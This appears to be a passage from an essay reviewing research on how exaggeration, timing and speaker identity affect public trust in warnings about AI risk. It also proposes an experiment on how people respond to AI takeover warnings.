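Unlike the studies so far, *The hype effect* measured whether people trusted the person making the claims, but the claims were in news about self-driving cars and finance. 622 Americans each watched one of ten videos, which differed in how much they exaggerated, whether the outcome was good or bad, and who had made them. Exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible people found the scientists.

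However, people who felt more anxious afterwards rated scientists, journalists and news sources as less credible. If anxiety causes distrust, a warning of extinction could make its speaker less credible even when it is accurate and carefully worded. But the researchers didn't assign people to feel anxious, so distrust could instead cause anxiety. For example, a viewer who already distrusts the makers of self-driving cars has more reason to be anxious about the cars.

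In surveys of American adults between 2023 and 2025, *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science is causing unintended consequences. This might weaken AI scientists' reassurances more than their warnings, since someone who thinks AI researchers are careless could readily believe one who admits it.

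In a 2023 experiment by Choi, people saw greater risks in AI when they read that its effects would come soon rather than in the distant future. Giving an early date could therefore make a warning more effective at first, but people might trust the speaker less if the date passes without a disaster.

Research on false alarms in weather warnings is mixed on how large that harm would be. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the warnings. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied coastal residents' responses to two hurricanes in 1996, found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated.

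A missed date for superintelligence differs a lot from both situations. Tornado warnings are frequent and cover a short period, so residents can learn how often they come true. A hurricane that turns away was still a real hurricane, which people saw on the news. If 2028 arrives without superintelligence, there may be nothing comparable to show that *AI 2027* was a near miss. But most people won't have heard enough dated AI forecasts to learn to ignore them. The harm to credibility may be greatest among journalists and officials who remember each forecast.

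### A better experiment

Much of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the studies measured different things. After reading about extinction, someone might raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%, trust the author less, and still prefer to sign a petition about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi would count that message as a success, Trippenbach and colleagues as a failure. An experiment on takeover warnings should measure all three responses in the same people.

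It could vary three features of a short article:

- **The speaker:** an AI company's chief executive or a university researcher.
- **The support:** a bare percentage, a step-by-step scenario or a documented incident.
- **The timing:** a specific year or no date.

These make twelve versions. If about 400 people read each one, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) between any two versions. The study would need 4,800 people for the twelve versions, the same number as in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, and another 400 to read about something unrelated.

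Afterwards, participants would estimate the probability of a takeover and rate the speaker's competence and honesty separately, since people might think an executive knows a great deal about AI but is trying to sell something. To measure willingness to act, the researchers could pay everyone a small bonus and let them donate part of it to a group that works on AI safety, which would be more convincing than asking what they would do. The researchers should ask the same questions a month later to see whether any effects had lasted.

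A follow-up could use a real forecast, such as Ajeya Cotra's six-month prediction about hidden rogue deployments, to test how missing a predicted date affects trust in the forecaster. Researchers would ask participants how much they trusted her before the deadline, then tell them what had happened and ask again. Half of the participants would see only the date, and half would also see that she had said "probably". If the forecast failed, the comparison would show whether stating uncertainty protects a forecaster's reputation.

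The same experiment should include AI researchers, who may react very differently from the public. The ten self-described experts at Harvard are far too few to show how researchers react. AI Impacts' last survey had 1,580 respondents, and a next round of the same size could test four of the twelve versions on nearly 400 people each.
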